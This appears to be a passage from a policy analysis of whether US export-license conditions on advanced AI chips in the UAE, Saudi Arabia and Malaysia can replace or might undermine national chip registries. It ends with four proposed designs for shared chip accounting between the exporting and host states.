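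Even if the allegation is false, it is a problem for the argument that exporter-side conditions can replace a national registry. BIS keeps license terms and company reports confidential. If it did not act on a breach by G42, outsiders could not tell whether it had weak evidence, wanted Emirati help against Iran or was protecting the president's family. An Emirati registry would have a similar conflict of interest because of Sheikh Tahnoon's government posts. Other countries would have reason to doubt the records of either BIS or the registry unless someone independent checked them.

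### How long the duties last

An AI chip may be useful for about five years, and American policy has changed several times in less than half that time. Suppose Microsoft installed a chip in Abu Dhabi at the end of 2024. Within two years, BIS would have issued the AI Diffusion Rule, announced its withdrawal, exempted Microsoft's Emirati sites from licensing and formally rescinded the rule.

US aims can change too. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has been prepared to license some H200s for Chinese buyers, so a condition meant to keep H200s out of China now matters less to the bureau. But a host government might still need to know where its own H200s are.

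A future administration could bring back stricter conditions. According to Just Security, the July 2026 decision may be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes. But new licenses would most easily cover new purchases. For the chips that G42 had already received without a license, BIS would probably have to require a report as a condition of further supply.

The UAE or Saudi Arabia could also end a national registry by repealing the law behind it. But they would have to decide to stop keeping the registry, whereas a US reporting duty can end as a side effect of a decision about trade or the war with Iran. Under the published rules, the fourth premise fails for the UAE. Congress could fix this by attaching a reporting duty to the chips themselves, as it did with safeguards for exported nuclear material.

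### What other governments can learn

Another government, such as India's, could estimate how many advanced AI chips the UAE might be able to house, but not how many are there. It could look up the totals that Microsoft has announced and the limit on G42's November 2025 purchases. It could also read the list of approved entities, though the list leaves G42's addresses blank. Satellite images would help it assess the buildings, and Just Security has used them to judge progress at Stargate UAE.

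Specialists have the same difficulty. Chavez, working from public sources, reported that three of the four major Gulf projects he examined had no publicly disclosed export licenses. BIS could share its records privately with allies, but it would decide which governments received them and what to leave out.

An international body that relied on US license files would have further problems. The files cover only exports, so they would leave out chips inside the United States and chips that China makes for itself. China would also have little reason to trust American figures for a campus that American companies help run. The fifth premise is true for BIS, at least where a license still requires reports, but it is true for other governments only if Washington chooses to share those reports.

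### Which purposes the conditions can serve

Exporter-side conditions could most plausibly replace a national registry for preventing chip diversion to China. The US government wants to prevent it, can get sellers' shipping records and can withhold the next delivery. It may also be a better judge of diversion than a host government that fears embarrassment or has approved the diversion itself. For Humain, US conditions could plausibly be enough for this purpose if they include inspections and customer lists. For G42, BIS would first have to restore regular reporting, or get the same information from Nvidia's tracking software or G42's own system. This assessment goes a little further than what Sacks and Lutnick have said, and it depends on license terms that are still unpublished.

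Exporter-side conditions cannot replace a national registry for domestic safety regulation. An Emirati regulator might want to know which companies could train a very large model, and might need the power to order a data center to stop. US conditions are mainly about Chinese access and military use, so a company could obey all of them and still train a model that endangered people in the UAE. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy argues that sellers of such general-purpose technology will find it very hard to rule out particular uses in advance. A regulator needs its own legal authority to deal with uses that appear later. It could save companies work by accepting the inventories they prepare for BIS, but it could not exercise BIS's powers. This conclusion is also an inference from what the published US rules cover.

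US conditions are least adequate on their own for verifying an international agreement. If the agreement limited each country's chips, its members would need comparable declarations from every country, including the United States, and inspectors whom all of them accepted, neither of which an exporter's private files can replace.

American shipping records could still help inspectors check a declaration. Suppose the UAE declared 300,000 chips, while US records showed that suppliers had delivered 340,000. If the UAE could prove that 10,000 had since failed or left the country, the inspectors would have 30,000 to ask about. Without the American figure, they might not know that any were missing. This check would only be possible if the UAE made a declaration and the United States let the inspectors see its records.

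## Do exporter-side conditions weaken national registries or help to build them?

American shipping records can help inspectors check an Emirati or Saudi declaration, but only if the country makes one. The US conditions may make that less likely.

Exporter-side conditions undermine a national registry if they make it less likely to be built, weaker or less independent than it would otherwise be. A weaker registry covers fewer chips or gives its inspectors less power. A registry is less independent if the exporting state, or a company that answers to that state, decides what goes into it or can shut it down.

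If a country is slow to build a registry, that alone does not show that US conditions undermined it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might have been just as slow without BIS's conditions on chip exports, because they lacked trained staff or saw no use for a registry. The same conditions can also help a registry in one way and weaken it in another. US pressure might lead a government to build a registry it would not otherwise have wanted, but leave it with one that records only what the US government cares about.

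### How the conditions could weaken a registry

US export conditions could weaken a national registry by giving a finance ministry a reason not to fund it. If an official in Abu Dhabi asked for 40 staff to count AI chips, the ministry might refuse on the grounds that the Americans already count them. That would be fair if BIS received a full count and shared it. But the ministry can't see the license terms, and since July 2026 G42 has had no published duty to report its new chips, so the ministry could be relying on a count that nobody is making.

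The people who know how to do the work may also end up at the companies. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, by Morgan Lewis (2026), calls data centers and their customers national security "first responders". It advises data centers that lease out equipment to specify in the contract who is responsible for getting exporters the information they need for a license. The information then goes from the data center to the exporter to BIS, without reaching the host government.

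The difference in penalties encourages the same habit, since a compliance manager with time to satisfy only one government would choose the US. Morgan Lewis cites a $140 million penalty on one exporter in July 2025, while the largest fine for breaking the UAE's own permit rules is about $545,000.

Secret license terms also make a regulator's job harder. If Saudi officials don't know what Humain's license requires, they don't know which records to ask for. A company that didn't want to hand over an inventory could claim that its license forbids sharing it, and the officials couldn't tell whether this was true.

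Finally, US conditions may make chip accounting look like a foreign demand. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, refused to accept conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing in his country. A chip registry bundled with such conditions could be rejected along with them, even though he did not object to counting chips. The Gulf states also have Chinese partners to consider. But a government could equally decide to keep its own records so that it depends less on Washington's.

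### How the same conditions could help

A regulator starting a registry from scratch has to decide what information to require, then wait while companies collect it. If Humain already sends BIS an inventory twice a year, as seems likely, a Saudi law could require a copy from the day it took effect.

The companies have also already paid for much of the monitoring, which weakens their usual objection to new reporting rules. G42 might welcome a registry law because it would impose some of the same compliance costs on less strict competitors in the UAE.

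Host-country officials can learn by working with American ones. According to the Federal Register notice for the July 2026 rule, BIS's officer in the UAE works closely with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. A local official who has compared a shipping list with the contents of a warehouse could do a similar check in a data center, while one who had only arranged the Americans' visit would have learned much less.

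Easier access to US chips could be the strongest incentive to build a national registry. If the United States sold chips more freely to countries with reliable national systems, that access might justify the expense of a registry. For this to work, Washington would have to reward the country's own system and not just the companies' controls.

Much depends on whether the host state has a legal right to companies' compliance records. If the UAE had that right, its regulator could readily get data from G42's compliance department. Otherwise, the department would mostly compete with the regulator for staff, and could pay them more.

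### The US–UAE working group

The working group is the best evidence that officials from both countries are cooperating on export controls. According to Bloomberg Government, the State Department described the group's March 26, 2026 meeting in Washington as "interagency" and promised deeper exchanges on the "implementation" of export control and investment screening rules. Implementation is the part most useful to a future registry because it includes checking permits, inspecting goods and tracing owners.

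The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards while preserving the UAE's sovereignty over its decisions. The department does not connect this reservation about sovereignty to a registry. It could mean that the UAE wants its own records, or that it wants fewer American demands.

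The two governments had agreed in May 2025 to set up a working group within 30 days. If this was the same group, it took ten months to hold its first meeting, which makes an intensive training program seem unlikely. No public account of the meeting mentions an Emirati chip count, a joint inspection or training for inspectors. The State Department did praise the progress of G42's Regulated Technology Environment, but that is a company's system, not the government's.

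The meeting therefore shows that officials were in contact, but not whether the Emirati side learned anything it would not have learned anyway. According to the Federal Register notice, the two countries have "long worked together" on the UAE's own technology protection measures, so some of the cooperation probably predates the chip conditions. It would be better evidence if the UAE added advanced AI chips to its own control list, though it would still be hard to tell whether this reflected what officials had learned or what Washington had asked for.

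### What the July 2026 rule rewards

The same notice calls the UAE "a regional leader in its implementation of a strategic trade control system". BIS then moved the country into a group made up mostly of US allies. This looks like a reward for a good national system. The UAE's ambassador welcomed the move that day as a product of decades of cooperation (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). His statement is some evidence that Emirati leaders don't resent the controls as a foreign imposition, although ambassadors usually welcome decisions that favor their country.

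For AI chips, however, BIS vets particular companies and agencies in the UAE rather than trusting the whole country. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs contrasts this with BIS's longstanding practice of trusting the state in most countries in the group. The firm finds the UAE's place in the group odd, because the country is outside the international export control regimes.

Vetting buyers one by one encourages them to spend compliance money on their own security. Suppose an Emirati bank wants 2,000 GB300s without a license. It can spend money on its own security and apply to BIS. A national registry might help its application a little, since BIS could consider the strength of Emirati controls, but the rule does not commit BIS to doing so. An Emirati minister therefore could not assure the bank that a registry law would get it the chips. The only standard the rule mentions is for a separate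 exception, and it includes the applicant's own compliance record.

The rule therefore supports both arguments. National trade controls probably helped the UAE win its new status, but the most valuable benefit, license-free chips, depends on company-level approval. BIS also had other reasons for the change, including Emirati support in the war with Iran and investment in the United States, so nobody can say how much the trade controls mattered.

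The rule may eventually allow a rough comparison between the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because G42 can now receive chips without conditions while Humain still needs licenses. If conditions discourage registries, the UAE should become more likely than Saudi Arabia to build one. A few months without an Emirati registry is too short a period to test this, and even several years of evidence would be hard to interpret because the two countries differ in many other ways.

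### Malaysia's permit and what followed

Malaysia has gone further than either Gulf state in making its own rules for AI chips. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). He had formed a task force with the digital minister. On July 14, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit.

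MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) describes the permit as a way to close gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods. It also warns companies about "secondary sanctions", meaning that breaking other countries' rules could hurt their business. The ministry had apparently still not listed the chips by July 2026, when Malaysia filed a notice with the World Trade Organization. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), as the notice is titled, calls them "unlisted strategic goods".

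The permit applies to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so it does not produce a count of chips in the country. It may not cover every chip that leaves, either. The law firm Rahmat Lim explains in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that the underlying law requires 30 days' notice only when the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. An exporter sending H100s to an ordinary Chinese cloud company might honestly see no such link. Rahmat Lim was unsure whether the ministry would insist on notice in every case. Deliberate violations carry fines of up to 20 million ringgit for a company and up to 10 years in prison for an individual.

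Rahmat Lim also points out that the directive covers any chip that meets its technical specifications, regardless of origin, although MITI's announcement mentions only American chips. Malaysia evidently borrowed from the US list, since its codes 3U090 and 4U090 closely resemble the American 3A090 and 4A090. But an equally powerful Chinese chip would need a permit under the same circumstances, so in this respect the directive goes beyond what Washington had asked for.

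The permit's limits became clear in November 2026. Sixteen months after it began, the ministry and customs were still trying to determine whether chips had left the country legally, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026). Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, the company under US investigation. He said he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own data centers.

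On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips (also reported in CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". According to The News International, the list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. BIS might refuse because the registry would be public and US law generally keeps such information confidential.

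American secrecy only partly explains why Malaysia's regulator was uninformed. Before November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia didn't need a US license, so BIS would have had few license reports to share. Malaysia could also have required importers to identify themselves, but had not done so. Its experience before November shows that a country with few exporter-side conditions doesn't necessarily build a registry of its own.

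Malaysia is now planning to collect the information itself. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they bring in. Johari announced this on November 12, a week before the US license requirement for Malaysia took effect.

Banks had already reacted to the prospect of US controls. According to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026), banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The threat of losing market access gave the government a strong reason to show that it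 could monitor chips.

Malaysia also had a domestic reason for a law. In October, before these announcements, the economy ministry was preparing a data center bill to deal with pressure on energy and water, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes a planned law that would require disclosure of AI chip imports and power use, and would charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This is probably the same bill. If so, Malaysia might well have regulated data centers without American pressure, which may have added the requirement to disclose chip imports.

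The power figures would be a weak check on the chip figures, because low power use could mean either that chips were missing or that customers weren't using them. Physical audits could show which, and Tom's Hardware also criticizes the lack of them. Separately, Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes proposed amendments to the trade law that would strengthen officers' powers to examine goods, documents and digital data during inspections.

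The law's planned scope is the clearest sign of lost independence. Data centers will not have to declare GPUs that fall outside US export controls, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). This would leave out weaker chips and perhaps some Chinese ones, depending on how Malaysia treats US claims over chips made with American technology. If Malaysia tied the duty to declare directly to the US list and BIS later dropped the H200 from it, Malaysian data centers could stop declaring their H200s. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that in November Malaysia was still asking Washington to clarify the new rules before passing them on to 117 approved data center projects.

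US pressure therefore probably made a Malaysian chip record more likely but less independent. The 2025 permit came soon after the American request, which makes the first effect fairly convincing, at least for the permit. Neither effect can be measured, because we can't observe what Malaysia would have done without the pressure. Malaysia is also an imperfect guide to the Gulf. The 2025 permit followed diplomatic pressure, not license conditions on particular companies, and Malaysian ministers do not face a dominant chip buyer whose chairman is the national security adviser.

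### Ways for both states to keep accounts

The United States and a host state could share the work of accounting in several ways, including the four designs below. Neither Gulf government has publicly proposed any of them.

| Design | Who gains | Who would probably object | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One declaration sent to both states | Companies, which prepare one report; the host regulator | Cloud companies that don't want the host to see their customers | Both states receive the same false figures |
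| A shared record format | Both regulators, which can compare records easily | Companies that have to rebuild their databases | The states agree on a format but never exchange data |
| Host inspectors present at US checks | Host inspectors, who learn the work | BIS, if it fears they will warn the company | The inspectors watch but never make visits of their own |
| Chip approval tied to a host registry law | Other governments; smaller buyers, if approval covers the whole country | The host government; Nvidia, if sales have to wait | The host passes a law and doesn't enforce it |

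A single declaration would be easiest to start in Saudi Arabia, where Humain probably already reports to BIS. Humain would send the same inventory to BIS and a Saudi authority on the same day, and could put customer names in a separate file with tighter access limits. The two governments could check that their inventories matched, without showing each other the files, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each one, which changes if anyone alters a single figure.

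Both governments could receive the same report and it could still be false, so someone would have to inspect the chips. The duty to report to the Saudi authority would also have to come from Saudi law. Otherwise the reports to both governments could end once Humain no longer needed a license. In the UAE, the design would need a new reporting duty from the start, because G42's exemption contains none.

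With a shared format, each state would keep its own records but use the same units, dates and categories. Units currently differ, with Microsoft describing its UAE approvals in A100-equivalents and Commerce setting G42's limit in GB300-equivalents. A useful format would record each chip's serial number, model, holder, site and status, such as working, under repair or destroyed. In the nuclear field, Australia is developing a common format with its partners.

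A shared format would cost little and threaten few interests, so it's probably the easiest of the four to agree on. If BIS wrote it alone, though, the format might cover Chinese ownership but leave out Chinese chips. The host state should be able to add its own categories and include chips that the United States doesn't control.

US officials and Singaporean law enforcement visited Megaspeed together in 2025, which sets a precedent for joint inspections. In Abu Dhabi, BIS could choose the site and a random list of serial numbers, and share both with its Emirati colleagues only on the morning of the visit, leaving little time to warn the company. The Emirati officials would enter under their own legal authority, help find the chips and write their own report. With practice, they could take over much of the checking, which would help BIS because it has few officers abroad.

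Emirati inspectors might still hesitate to report a loss at G42. The presence of Americans would help, since the inspectors' superiors could not easily hide a discrepancy that BIS had also recorded. But if BIS stopped visiting once G42 no longer needed licenses, the inspectors would lose this protection as well as the training they get from the Americans.

A national registry would be most likely if chip approval depended on a registry law. The United States could let any ordinary buyer import chips without a license if the buyer's country requires every large holder to declare its chips and lets outside auditors check the declarations. The Emirati bank and every other company waiting for approval would then gain from a national registry. American nuclear suppliers have long required comparable national accounting from their customers, including the UAE.

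The host government might reject the offer as interference, or accept it but understaff the new office. The United States might also waive the requirement for a country whose help it needed, as nuclear suppliers did for India. To discourage host governments from passing a law and not enforcing it, the United States could release chips in stages, with each stage depending on auditors having completed inspections.

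This design also carries the greatest risk to independence, because Washington would help decide what the law contained. The host could limit that risk by writing its own definition of advanced AI chips and continuing to require their declaration even if the United States withdrew its approval or stopped requiring licenses.
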